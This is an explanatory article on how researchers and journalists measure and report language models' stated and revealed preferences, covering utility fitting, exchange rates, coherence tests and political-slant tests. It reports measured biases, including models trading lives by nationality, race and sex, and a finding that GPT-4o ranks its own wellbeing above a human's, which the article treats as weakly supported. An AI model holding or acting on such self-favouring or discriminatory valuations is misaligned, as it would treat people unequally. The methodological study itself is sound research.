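# Reporting formats for AI models' measured preferences and values

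## What a published number about an AI model's values measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. When users ask them which policy is fairer or which of two outcomes is worse, the answers show some regularity, which several organisations now measure. These organisations publish ranked lists of outcomes, rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another, positions on a political map and the share of answers that are slanted. They commonly present these figures as evidence of what the model values.

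Academic teams, research non-profits, single authors, think tanks and companies all publish measurements of AI models' values, and newspapers run and publish their own tests. Anthropic, the laboratory that develops Claude, includes preference results in its system cards (the technical documents that accompany a new model), as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues note in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026). Ye, Jin and colleagues cite Rozado's 2023 single-author work on political orientation in *Large language model psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models. Brookings, a think tank, has published *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, and the company Trakkr runs a public tracker called *Political bias in AI*.

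*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025) reported that OpenAI's model GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one life in Japan. The researchers calculated that ratio from the model's choices rather than asking for it directly. They showed GPT-4o many pairs of short descriptions of the state of the world, labelled A and B, asked which it would prefer, and told it to respond with the letter only. They then fitted a curve to the choices and calculated the ratio from the curve. They add that the same model, if asked outright, may deny preferring one country's population to another's.

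The other claim comes from a Washington Post test of June 2026. Eighty percent of the answers from GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, contained only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The Post asked political questions with personalisation switched off and requested written answers of 30 words, which journalists then graded as left, right or mixed, as Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026) describes. The Seoul newspaper article *AI 정치성향, 챗GPT ‘좌편향’…제미나이만 ‘중립’* (문, 2026) adds that the Post asked each question five times. People derived both this percentage and the GPT-4o ratio from the models' short answers, using different methods.

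### Terms

*Elicitation* means getting a model to express a preference by giving it a question or task. The *response format* is the form the model's answer must take, such as a letter, a point on a rating scale or free text. The *reporting format* is the form in which the publisher presents the result, such as a ranking, a ratio, a point on a map or a distribution. These are separate decisions, so the same set of A-or-B answers can appear as a ranking in one publication and as a political map in another.

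Ye and colleagues sort the ways of eliciting answers into structured tests, open-ended conversations and simulations in which the model acts inside a described situation. Structured tests are easy to score and to repeat on a large scale, but they bear little resemblance to ordinary use. Open-ended conversations and simulations are closer to ordinary use but harder to standardise, score and reproduce.

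A *forced choice* is a question that requires the model to pick one of the offered options, none of which is neutral. A *neutral option* is an answer such as "equal" or "it depends". *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that a forced choice between two options merges strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty into a single outcome. For example, a single answer of "A" could come from a model with a firm preference or from a model with none.

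A *utility* is a number that researchers fit to a model's choices so that outcomes the model picks more often score higher. An *exchange rate* is the number of units of one outcome that have the same fitted utility as one unit of another. A *value profile* is a set of scores for one model on several values or issues, such as tradition, security and equality.

None of these definitions requires that the model feel or want anything. Ye and colleagues use words such as "values" for systematic patterns in a model's responses and make no claim about an underlying psychological state. Wang and colleagues likewise restrict "preference" to a disposition to choose one thing over another. Mazeika and colleagues go further and argue that the choices of large models are coherent enough to show that value systems have emerged in a meaningful sense. A reader can reject that interpretation and still accept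 the ten-to-one rate as a correct calculation.

The last pair of terms comes from economics and related fields. A *stated preference* is what a model says it prefers when asked directly, and a *revealed preference* is what its choices in a concrete situation imply. Economists separated the two because what people say about themselves often differs from what they do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. It defines stated preferences as the principles a model expresses in response to general prompts, and revealed preferences as the patterns in its decisions when the prompt describes a detailed scenario.

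Wang and colleagues consider that usage too loose. They argue that a prompt that puts the model at the controls of a runaway trolley is still a hypothetical question, because the model has no reason to infer that the choice is real. In their 2026 experiments on 20 models, each model names the task it prefers on the first line of its response and then has to carry out that task. Readers cannot tell from the label alone which sense an author means, so it is safer to look at what the model had to do. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, describe their main method as asking for stated preferences, but their robustness appendix calls the results of the same A-or-B questions revealed preferences.

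### Order, distance and ratio

A number assigned to an outcome can carry one of three amounts of information. A reader who assumes it carries more than it does can draw false conclusions from correct data.

The least demanding use of the scores is to rank options. If a model always picks a holiday over a bicycle and a bicycle over a mug, scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent those choices as well as scores of 300, 2 and 1 do. If preferences cover every pair (completeness) and never run in a circle (transitivity), a utility function *U* can represent them, with *U*(x) > *U*(y) exactly when the model prefers x to y. Mazeika and colleagues note that this function is unique only up to monotonic transformations. Any relabelling that keeps the order is therefore equally good, and the gaps between the scores mean nothing.

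Researchers interpret the gaps between utilities using how often a model picks each option. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average, following a bell curve, and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time. If the model picks each of two outcomes half the time, the gap between their averages is zero. If it picks one outcome 70 percent of the time, the gap is about 0.52 standard deviations of the difference between the two utilities; at 90 percent, it is about 1.28. Like the Celsius scale, this scale has an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero, since adding 10 to every utility changes no predicted choice. A reader can therefore say that the gap between a holiday and a bicycle is twice the gap between a bicycle and a mug, but not that the holiday is worth twice as much as the bicycle.

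Even the distances between scores can mislead, because they come from how consistently a model chooses one outcome over another. A model that picks 11 dollars over 10 dollars every time has a very consistent preference, but little is at stake, and only comparisons with other outcomes can show that.

A ratio is meaningful only for quantities with a true zero. The number of lives has one, so ten lives are twice as many as five, but the utilities behind an exchange rate do not have one. The rate can still be a ratio because it compares the numbers of lives at which the utilities are equal, and never divides one utility by another. In principle, a researcher could find the rate from the order of the model's preferences alone, by offering one Japanese life against two American lives, then five, then ten, until the model's choices split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve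 of utility against quantity for each country and calculate the rate from the curves, so its accuracy depends on the shape they assumed for the curve.

Percentages of slanted answers also have a real zero, so they can be compared as ratios. In the Washington Post test, 80 percent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, against 40 percent for Grok 4.3, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI. GPT-5.5 gave such answers twice as often on that set of questions. This does not mean it is twice as far to the left, because the journalists counted one-sided answers and did not measure how extreme each one was.

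### What moves an answer

Whichever scale a publisher chooses, the model's answers vary with conditions that have little to do with the outcomes being compared. Some of these conditions vary within a single study, but when one stays fixed throughout, the published number applies to that setting.

- Random sampling affects almost every answer. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random, so an identical question can return A now and B a minute later. A setting, the temperature, governs how much the draw varies. Mazeika and colleagues found that the average utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed with temperature (correlations above 0.99), while GPT-4o's were more sensitive to the number of repeats.
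- The order of the options can pull a model towards one position whatever stands there. On pairs where neither model had a firm preference, GPT-4o often favoured the letter A and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Wang and colleagues still observed large position biases in several of the 20 models they tested in 2026.
- Wording includes more than the choice of words. Researchers have varied punctuation, capital letters, spacing and typing errors, and have replaced the labels A and B with 1 and 2 or Red and Blue.
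- Language matters in the same way, even where a translation keeps the meaning. Mazeika and colleagues put their questions in English and six other languages.
- The system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the user's message. It can assign the model a role, and roles have large effects. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as named US politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98. As Sanders and as Donald Trump they correlated at 0.13, which is close to no relation at all.
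- Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a tester can often switch this on or off. Ye and colleagues report that prompts for step-by-step reasoning reduce some biases in psychological tests.
- The model version changes whenever a company replaces a product. GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 share a maker and a family name, but a result for one is weak evidence about the other until somebody repeats the test.

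Studies disagree about how much wording and format affect the results. Mazeika and colleagues report high correlations between the utilities they obtained from GPT-4o across languages, phrasings and option labels. Ye and colleagues, surveying many studies, call the findings on reliability mixed: some models give consistent answers across paraphrases and translations, but other studies find that small changes in format or option order shift the output systematically. Part of the disagreement may come from how consistency is measured. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes range from receiving $500,000 to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, and no plausible rewording will reverse a model's preference between those two. Such easy pairs keep the correlation across a whole list high even if the model's preference flips on many close pairs.

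Repeating a question reduces only the error from random sampling. A thousand runs of one English question with the same option always first will give a very precise figure for that question in that order, but no information about other orders, wordings or languages. The standard way to correct for order is *counterbalancing*, which means asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers. A *prompt variant*, which is a rewording, translation or reformatting that should leave the meaning unchanged, serves the same purpose for wording and language.

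### Twenty answers, several reports

In an invented example of this reporting decision, a model compares two outcomes, X and Y, twenty times, with X first in ten trials and second in the other ten. Real studies use the same design. For example, the NeurIPS 2025 version of Mazeika and colleagues' paper describes sampling each pair twenty times, ten times in each order. The invented model answers as follows.

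| | Picks X | Picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| X first | 9 | 1 |
| X second | 5 | 5 |
| Both orders | 14 | 6 |

Three publishers can report the same data correctly in different ways. One writes that the model prefers X, another that it picks X 70 percent of the time, and a third that it picks X 90 or 50 percent of the time, depending on the order of the options.

"Prefers X" gives only the ranking of the two outcomes, and would be just as true of a model that picked X eleven times out of twenty as of one that picked it all twenty times. "70 percent" is the counterbalanced figure. It shows the strength of the preference and allows a calculation of the distance between the outcomes, but the model did not pick X 70 percent of the time in either order. A model that picked X seven times out of ten in both positions would get the same 70 percent. Separate figures for the two orders are needed to distinguish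 these models, because they show the *position effect*, the part of a choice that depends on where an option appears rather than on its content.

The average depends on the choice of method. Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of position as a separate term in a Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that converts results of paired contests into scores, instead of pooling the two orders. In its simplest form, the model works with odds. The odds of picking X are 9 to 1 when X comes first and 1 to 1 when it comes second. Both results in this example fit a preference for X and a pull towards the first option that are equally strong, each tripling the odds. The two effects multiply to nine when X is first and cancel when X is second. Without the position effect, the odds of picking X are 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

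Twenty answers is also a small sample. A fair coin comes up heads 14 or more times in about 6 percent of runs of twenty tosses, so a model with no preference would sometimes produce this total. The evidence for a position effect is no stronger. If a model chose X 14 times in all, chance alone would produce a gap of four or more between the two orders about one time in seven.

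## Utility rankings from repeated either-or choices

Asking a model to choose between outcomes X and Y twenty times shows, at best, which one it picks more often. To rank hundreds of outcomes, researchers need thousands of such comparisons and a formula that combines them into one list. The choice of formula matters because readers can mistake its assumptions for measurements. One example is the procedure Mazeika and colleagues used for the GPT-4o figures.

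### From 500 descriptions to one list

Mazeika and colleagues started with 500 one-sentence descriptions of things that might happen. In some, "you" receive a kayak or become a fry cook at McDonald's. In others, global poverty falls by 10 percent or Japan grants citizenship to a selection of AI systems. They presented the descriptions in pairs and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" For each pair, they sampled twenty counterbalanced answers at a temperature of 1 and combined them into one percentage. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models.

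Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and testing them all would take almost 2.5 million answers per model. The researchers asked about 8,965 pairs, about 7 percent of the total, and chose them in rounds. The first round compares each outcome with two others chosen at random, and the software fits provisional utilities to the results. Later rounds favour pairs of outcomes that have similar provisional utilities and few comparisons so far, because comparing outcomes with very different utilities gives little information about either. The software refits the utilities after each batch of up to 500 pairs.

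This way of choosing pairs makes raw win rates misleading. An outcome near the top of the list is mostly compared with other strong outcomes, so it may win only slightly more than half its comparisons. The fitted utilities account for the strength of the alternatives. The researchers check these utilities against randomly drawn pairs that they leave out of the fit.

### Where the distances come from

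The formula is a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome two numbers, an average utility μ and a variance σ², which describes how widely the utility varies from one answer to the next. The predicted probability that the model picks X over Y is

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ²_X + σ²_Y)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a gap on the bell curve into a probability. For 500 outcomes there are 1,000 numbers to estimate. The software adjusts them until the predicted percentages come as close as possible to the observed ones.

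With both variances set to 1, the running example's 70 percent corresponds to a gap of about 0.74 between the averages, and 90 percent corresponds to a gap of about 1.81. These gaps are the earlier 0.52 and 1.28 multiplied by the square root of two, because the difference between two utilities with variance 1 has a variance of 2. If both variances were 4, the same 70 percent would correspond to a gap of about 1.48. Readers therefore need the variances as well as the averages to work out how often the model would pick one outcome over another.

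The choices establish only an order, so the distances between options depend on an assumption about how choice rates relate to gaps in utility. Two other common formulas are based on slightly different assumptions.

A Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive strength π and predicts that X beats Y with probability π_X / (π_X + π_Y). The difference between the logarithms of two options' strengths is the logarithm of the odds that the first beats the second. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, uses the same curve on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Elo ratings usually change after every game, by an amount proportional to the difference between the actual and predicted results. The final ratings can therefore depend on the order of the games, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once.

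| Share of choices for X | Thurstonian gap, variances of 1 | Bradley-Terry gap, log-odds | Elo gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 147 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 99% | 3.29 | 4.60 | 798 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the proportions within a column matter. On the Thurstonian scale the 99 percent gap is 4.4 times the 70 percent gap, and on the other two scales it is 5.4 times. All three formulas give the same order, but not the same relative distances between the extremes and the middle.

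Twenty answers per pair do little to settle that disagreement. A model that picks X 99 percent of the time will give twenty identical answers in about 82 percent of twenty-answer sets, and one that picks X 90 percent of the time will do so in about 12 percent. A unanimous result is therefore compatible with a wide range of utility gaps, and the listed gap depends on the outcomes' other comparisons and on the assumed curve.

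Researchers can use lotteries to check the distances between utilities without relying on the noise model alone. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Under expected-utility theory, the utility of that lottery is exactly halfway between the utilities of its two outcomes. The average deviation from expected utility was smaller in models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (a correlation of −0.87). This suggests that the distances carry some information beyond the order, at least in the more capable models, but it does not validate any particular gap in a particular model's list.

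### A ranking of films

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, used a Bradley-Terry model to rank 200 films by the preferences of eight language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. Forty of the films had both critical acclaim and high box-office revenue, eighty had only the acclaim and eighty only the revenue. Each prompt gave two film titles in random order, with their years, and asked which film the model preferred. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer, and ran 4,000 comparisons five times per model.

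Every model chose films with only critical acclaim over films with only commercial success in most comparisons, from 65.6 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 87.8 percent (GPT-5.4). *Spirited Away* and *The Godfather* topped the combined list, and *The Angry Birds Movie* was among the lowest.

The study shows that a choice rate and a fitted probability can mean different things. When Jee and Shaw repeated the same question ten times, the models gave their usual answer between 95.9 and 100 percent of the time. A fitted probability comes from each film's wins and losses against many opponents, and is closer to a forecast for a pair nobody has asked about. A fitted probability of 80 percent therefore does not mean that the model would change its answer one time in five.

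The frequency of cycles is a measure of how consistent the answers were. In a cycle, a model picks film 1 over film 2, film 2 over film 3, and film 3 over film 1. The three choices within a triple of films can turn out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so coin tosses would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples. Jee and Shaw found them in 3.8 to 12.7 percent, depending on the model. Answers they simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry strengths contained cycles in 16.1 to 19.9 percent of triples. The real answers were more consistent than the simulated ones, which supports the order of the list but is another reason for caution about the distances between films on it.

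Films still changed position between runs, even when the wording was identical. The rank correlation between two runs averaged 0.925 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 0.831 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four of the models also answered differently worded questions. Asking which film the model liked more, or which was closer to its taste, gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Asking what it would recommend to a general audience gave a very different ranking, which correlated with the others at about 0.26 to 0.31. Readers of a headline such as "the AI's favourite films" would not learn that the ranking depends so much on the question.

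### Evidence that the choices are coherent

Utilities can be fitted to any set of answers, including random ones, so a ranking alone is not evidence of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4o with a simulated respondent that answers A or B at random.

| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Fit accuracy on held-out pairs | 92.0% | 50.3% |

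Average confidence is the share of answers that go to the more popular option in each pair, averaged over all pairs. With twenty answers per pair, random answers would score about 59 percent, because twenty coin tosses rarely split evenly and the more frequent side comes up 11.8 times on average. That 59 percent is the baseline for GPT-4o's score of 90.3 percent.

Fit accuracy is the stronger evidence. It is the percentage of pairs not used in the fit for which the fitted utilities predict the winning option. Random answers cannbe predicted, so the simulated respondent scores 50.3 percent. GPT-4o scores 92.0 percent, which means that its choices on some pairs strongly predict its choices on others. However, the researchers first reduce each percentage to a win or loss, so a pair that splits 55 to 45 counts as much as a unanimous one. They also draw the test pairs at random, so many are as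 easy as the choice between $500,000 and an asteroid impact. The average can therefore be high even if predictions are poor for outcomes of similar value.

The researchers also sampled triples of outcomes and found that cycles became rarer as models grew, falling below 1 percent in the largest. That figure does not apply to GPT-4o, whose cycle rate they report as a logarithm, −1.61, against −0.484 for random answers. These are about 2.5 and 33 percent if the base is 10, and higher if the logarithms are natural. Films are much closer in value than raises and asteroids, and Jee and Shaw deliberately asked more often about closely matched films, so the film study's higher cycle rates do not show that newer models are less coherent.

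Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple linear predictors to estimate an outcome's utility from the numbers a model computes internally while reading the outcome's description. The predictors performed near chance on the smallest Llama model, from the company Meta, and much better on larger ones, where they approached the accuracy of the ordinary fit. The larger models therefore contain information about the ranking. This does not show that the information works as a value system, because the predictors would also have some success with a model that only registers whether a sentence contains good or bad news.

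### The ladder test

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting utilities to a fixed list is too easy a test. If a model prefers a holiday to a bicycle, it should also prefer a better holiday to the same bicycle. To test whether models meet this requirement, they improved and worsened outcomes from the Utility Engineering list in small steps.

Each series of steps is called a ladder. The original statement is step 4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions below it and three better ones above. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged each ladder in three checks. It had to pick the better of any two steps at least 95 percent of the time, find no strong sign that the steps changed anything other than the intended property, and sort all seven steps into the right order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed all three checks.

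The tested models then compared every step with each of 30 unrelated statements at temperature 0. They made each comparison twenty times, ten in each order. Each combination of a ladder and a comparison statement gives a curve of seven choice rates, and each model produces 3,000 curves. *Strict monotonicity* is the share of curves that never fall from one step to the next.

A March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 percent without reasoning and 58.6 percent with it. The table lists the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both ways and the share of curves that show a statistically significant upward trend.

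| Model | Strict, no reasoning | Strict, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

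Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent and that size does not. Strict monotonicity rises with reasoning in five of the six models, and the medium-sized Mini beats the full GPT-5.4 in both settings. But the share of curves with a clear upward trend falls with reasoning in all six. One possible explanation is that reasoning makes models more likely to pick the same side at every step, which produces a flat curve that passes the strict test but has no upward trend.

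Passing is therefore weak evidence of a preference. A model that ignored the text and always answered A would pick each step half the time, averaged over the two orders. Its curves would all be flat, so it would score 100 percent.

A model can also fail by chance, because a single answer out of twenty changes a choice rate by five percentage points, which can break an otherwise rising curve. If a model would pick one step 50 percent of the time and the next 60 percent, then with twenty independent answers to each, the observed rate would fall from the first step to the second about one time in five. At temperature 0 the answers vary less than this, so sampling error probably explains a smaller share of the failures. Ajayi and colleagues describe two checks that would separate chance dips from real ones, but their tables do not include the results.

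Each curve also has six steps at which a dip would make it fail. If dips were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5.4's 58.6 percent would correspond to a dip at about 9 percent of steps, and its 41.3 percent to a dip at about 14 percent. Measures that tolerate small dips give more favourable results. The best-fitting curve that moves in only one direction explains, on average, 88 percent of the variation in GPT-5.4's choice rates without reasoning and 91 percent with it. Across the 16 model configurations, knowing the step significantly improved predictions of held-out choices for an average of 95 percent of ladders.

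The results also depend on the quality of the ladders. In the check for unintended changes, only 9 of the 146 ladders passed and 22 failed. The result was inconclusive for the other 115, which the researchers kept as long as they passed the other two checks. They acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for a model to distinguish. The results by topic need particular caution. Religion's score, for example, is one of the lowest but comes from a single ladder.

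### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies mostly test different things. Mazeika and colleagues ask whether one list can predict choices between outcomes that often lie far apart. Ajayi and colleagues ask whether a small improvement to an outcome ever lowers its choice rate against a third option. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second if its choices reliably reflect large differences between outcomes but not small ones.

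A dip in the choice rate is also a milder fault than a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues describe a failure as a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B and an improved A to A, but prefers B to the improved A. A cycle occurs only when the choice rate drops below 50 percent. A fall from 90 to 80 percent fails the strict test even though the model still picks both versions of A over B. Counting the curves that cross 50 percent more than once would isolate the serious cases. The paper defines such a measure but doesn't report its results.

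The contrast between direct and indirect comparisons may be the most informative finding. When GPT-5.4 chose between two steps of the same ladder, it picked the better one 99.0 percent of the time without reasoning and 99.4 percent with it. Ajayi and colleagues take this as proof that the model understands the order of the steps, and that its failures when comparing steps with other statements are therefore real incoherence. The result also reveals a problem with the utility scale. If the 99 percent rate held for neighbouring steps, the Thurstonian formula with variances of 1 would put each step 3.29 above the one before, and the whole ladder would span almost 20 units. The utilities in Mazeika and colleagues' entire list of outcomes run from roughly −3 to 3.

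A single set of distances cannot easily fit both figures. Two nearly identical options are easy to compare because only one thing differs; 11 dollars always beats 10, for example. But the same small difference may hardly matter when each is compared with an unrelated option. The Thurstonian model cannot represent this because it treats the random variation in each outcome's utility as independent. The ladder results are therefore stronger evidence against reading the fitted gaps as strengths of preference than against the broad order of the list.

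The studies disagree about model size. Mazeika and colleagues found that fit accuracy rose with MMLU scores across their models (a correlation of 0.76). In the ladder test, however, the small Llama-3.1-8B, the only model in both studies, scored 60.0 percent without reasoning, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. This result is not enough to overturn the earlier finding, because flat curves inflate the strict score, but it shows that the link between size and coherence depends on the measure. Running both tests on the same current models would help resolve the disagreement.

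### What a ranking can claim

A well-fitted ranking supports the claim that a particular model, asked in a particular way, usually picks outcomes near the top of the list over outcomes near the bottom. It does not show that the model likes the top outcomes, since every outcome on the list could be a disaster. Jee and Shaw make a related point about films. An acclaimed film could win because the chooser is attracted to it or averse to its rival, and the fitted strengths would be the same.

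Comparing utilities between models also depends on the models assuming the same background. The prompt describes only an event, so each model may fill in a different state of the world. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a model that already believes cancer has been cured and so may assign little utility to the news that it has been. They report little distortion in practice but advise against treating utilities from different models as perfectly comparable. They also note that absolute prohibitions fit badly on such a scale. A rule against ever doing something would need an infinite utility, but the list can only show it as a low position.

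A report should first accompany a ranking with the fit's accuracy on held-out pairs and the score for random answers. It should also give accuracy separately for closely ranked pairs, since predictions for these can be near random even when overall accuracy is 92 percent.

The second is the number of ties. If 500 utilities were spread evenly from −3 to 3, with variances of 1, neighbours in the list would differ by 0.012. The model would pick the higher one 50.3 percent of the time, and a direct test would need more than 80,000 answers to distinguish this from an even split. With outcomes 15 places apart, the model would pick the higher one 55 percent of the time, and the 70 percent in the running example would correspond to a gap of about 62 places. A numbered list makes all these differences look equally real. Forced choice adds to the problem, and Mazeika and colleagues argue that some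 models express indifference by always picking the same letter.

The third is an interval for each rank. Publishers can calculate one by resampling the recorded answers many times, refitting the utilities each time and noting the range of positions each outcome takes. This covers random variation in the answers but not the effect of which pairs the software selected. To measure that effect, they need to repeat the whole procedure, as Jee and Shaw did five times. The intervals will probably differ in width along the list. Jee and Shaw concentrated their last round of questions on the top quarter, so their data give more information about the order of the best films than about that of the worst.

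## Exchange rates between outcomes

A ranking can put saving a patient in Japan above saving one in the United States without showing how many American patients would be valued as much as one Japanese patient. To calculate such figures, Mazeika and colleagues took a set of goods, such as lives in different countries, and a set of amounts, and made an outcome from each combination. GPT-4o then chose between these outcomes in pairs, and the researchers fitted utilities to its choices with the Thurstonian model, as they had for the main list.

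### From utilities to a rate

For each good, the researchers draw a curve through the utilities of its different amounts:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of units and ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 1 is zero, b is the utility of a single unit. The slope, a, determines how fast utility rises with N. Every doubling of N adds the same utility, so going from one life to two adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

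The first stage does not require the utilities to follow such a curve, or even to rise with the quantity of a good. An outside critic who reran the released code found that this stage sometimes made errors such as ranking receiving $600,000 above receiving $800,000, and objected that these errors feed into the curves. Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that some noise is unavoidable and that repeated runs gave nearly identical rates. He also argued for keeping the two stages separate, because this meant the data could have contradicted the logarithmic shape.

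Mazeika and colleagues drop a good if the mean squared error of its curve exceeds 0.05. At that limit, a typical outcome lies about 0.22 above or below the curve. The rule removes goods whose utilities are scattered widely around their curve, but a good whose utility hardly changes with the amount can easily pass, and such flat curves produce the largest exchange rates.

To find a rate, the researchers look for amounts of two goods, i and j, that have equal utility. If both curves have the same slope, then

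a ln N_i + b_i = a ln N_j + b_j

and therefore

N_j / N_i = exp((b_i − b_j) / a).

One unit of good i is worth exp((b_i − b_j) / a) units of good j, and the rate is the same for one unit as for a thousand.

With unequal slopes, the rate depends on the amount. The equation becomes

N_j = exp((b_i − b_j) / a_j) × N_i^(a_i / a_j).

Suppose that the slope is 0.4 for good i and 0.5 for good j, and that one unit of i has 1.15 more utility than one unit of j. One unit of i is then worth about 10 units of j, but 100 units of i are worth about 400, or four units of j each. At 1,000 units of i, the rate falls to about 2.5. One unit of j is worth about 0.056 units of i, which implies a rate of about 18 units of j per unit of i.

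Mazeika and colleagues combine the calculations in both directions so that their rates are reciprocal. For example, if one life in Japan equals ten in the United States, one life in the United States equals a tenth of a life in Japan. They say only that they compare the goods at "some amount", so readers need the slopes to know whether a published rate would hold for other numbers of lives.

### Small gaps and large ratios

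The formula divides the utility gap by the slope and exponentiates the result, so modest differences can become very large ratios. The table's first column shows how often a model would pick one unit of i over one unit of j if both utilities had a variance of 1.

| Choice rate for one unit of i | Utility gap | Rate with a = 0.5 | Rate with a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.74 | 4.4 | 19 |
| 79% | 1.15 | 10 | 100 |
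| 90% | 1.81 | 38 | 1,400 |

Halving the slope squares the exchange rate, so two models could both choose one Japanese patient over one American patient 79 percent of the time, yet have rates of 10 and 100. Both models prefer the Japanese patient equally strongly, but the second model's choices respond less to the number of people saved, so it takes many more American patients to balance that preference. If the number had no effect, the slope would be zero and no finite number of American patients would be enough.

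A high exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between groups, weak sensitivity to numbers, or both. Publishing a and b alongside the rate would let readers tell these cases apart.

An error in the utility gap multiplies or divides the exchange rate instead of adding to it, because the logarithm of the rate is the gap divided by the slope. For example, if the gap is 1.15 with a standard error of 0.2, and the slope is 0.5, the logarithm of the rate is 2.3, with a standard error of 0.4 and a 95 percent interval from about 1.5 to 3.1. The rate itself is then about 10, with an interval from about 4.6 to 22.

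With a slope of 0.25, the rate is 100 and the interval runs from about 21 to 480. A publisher who calculated a symmetric interval on the ordinary scale would get roughly −60 to 260, which includes negative numbers of lives. The interval from 21 to 480 is too narrow, because it treats the slope as exact. Resampling the model's answers and repeating both fits each time would account for the uncertainty in the slope.

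Averages should also use the logarithmic scale. If one model has a rate of 10 and another 0.1, their preferences are equal and opposite, but the ordinary average is 5.05. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and converts the result back, is 1. Mazeika and colleagues use the geometric mean when they combine rates from several models or goods.

### The GPT-4o results

The best-known rates are for GPT-4o and date from February 2025. Mazeika and colleagues report rates of about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Their chart of countries puts Nigeria at the top, followed by Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and, last, the United States.

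A third chart compares the wellbeing of named people and AI systems in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of life in full health. Malala Yousafzai, the education campaigner, is at the top and Vladimir Putin is at the bottom. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o is selfish, because it ranks its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that it ranks other AI agents above certain people.

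The ratios on this chart need more caution than those for countries. The chart's scale runs from 0.00001 to 1,000, but the plotted utilities cover only amounts from 0.1 to 10 years, a hundredfold range. A rate above 100 or below 0.01 therefore requires extending at least one curve beyond those amounts. The ranking of people may be reliable even where the ratio depends mostly on the assumed curve.

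The evidence of selfishness is also weak. The outcomes meant to represent GPT-4o's own wellbeing refer only to "You", which the model may not interpret as an AI system. In a smaller test on GPT-4o mini, the critic found that life years for "you" scored much higher than life years for "you" described as an AI assistant. If the model had already interpreted "you" as itself, adding the description should have made little difference.

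### Reruns on newer models

In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (October 2025), the blogger Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and other groups, comparing how many people in each category a model would save from terminal illness. Some of the results were more extreme than GPT-4o's.

| Model | Groups compared | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | White lives per Black life | 8 |
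| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | White lives per South Asian life | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | White lives per Black life | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Men's lives per woman's life | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | White lives per non-white life | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Men's lives per woman's life | 4.35 |

GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 treated the other racial groups almost equally. Only xAI's Grok 4 Fast treated people almost equally by both race and sex. Because this matches Elon Musk's stated views, Arctotherium believes xAI intended it, but offers no direct evidence and asks the company to explain how it happened.

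Arctotherium's charts use the median category as their reference, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' chart of countries uses Japan. Changing the reference moves every bar but leaves the ratio between any two groups unchanged. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal differences in height represent equal ratios. Arctotherium cut off the charts where ratios reached 1,000 to 1 or more, because the longest bars made the others hard to compare.

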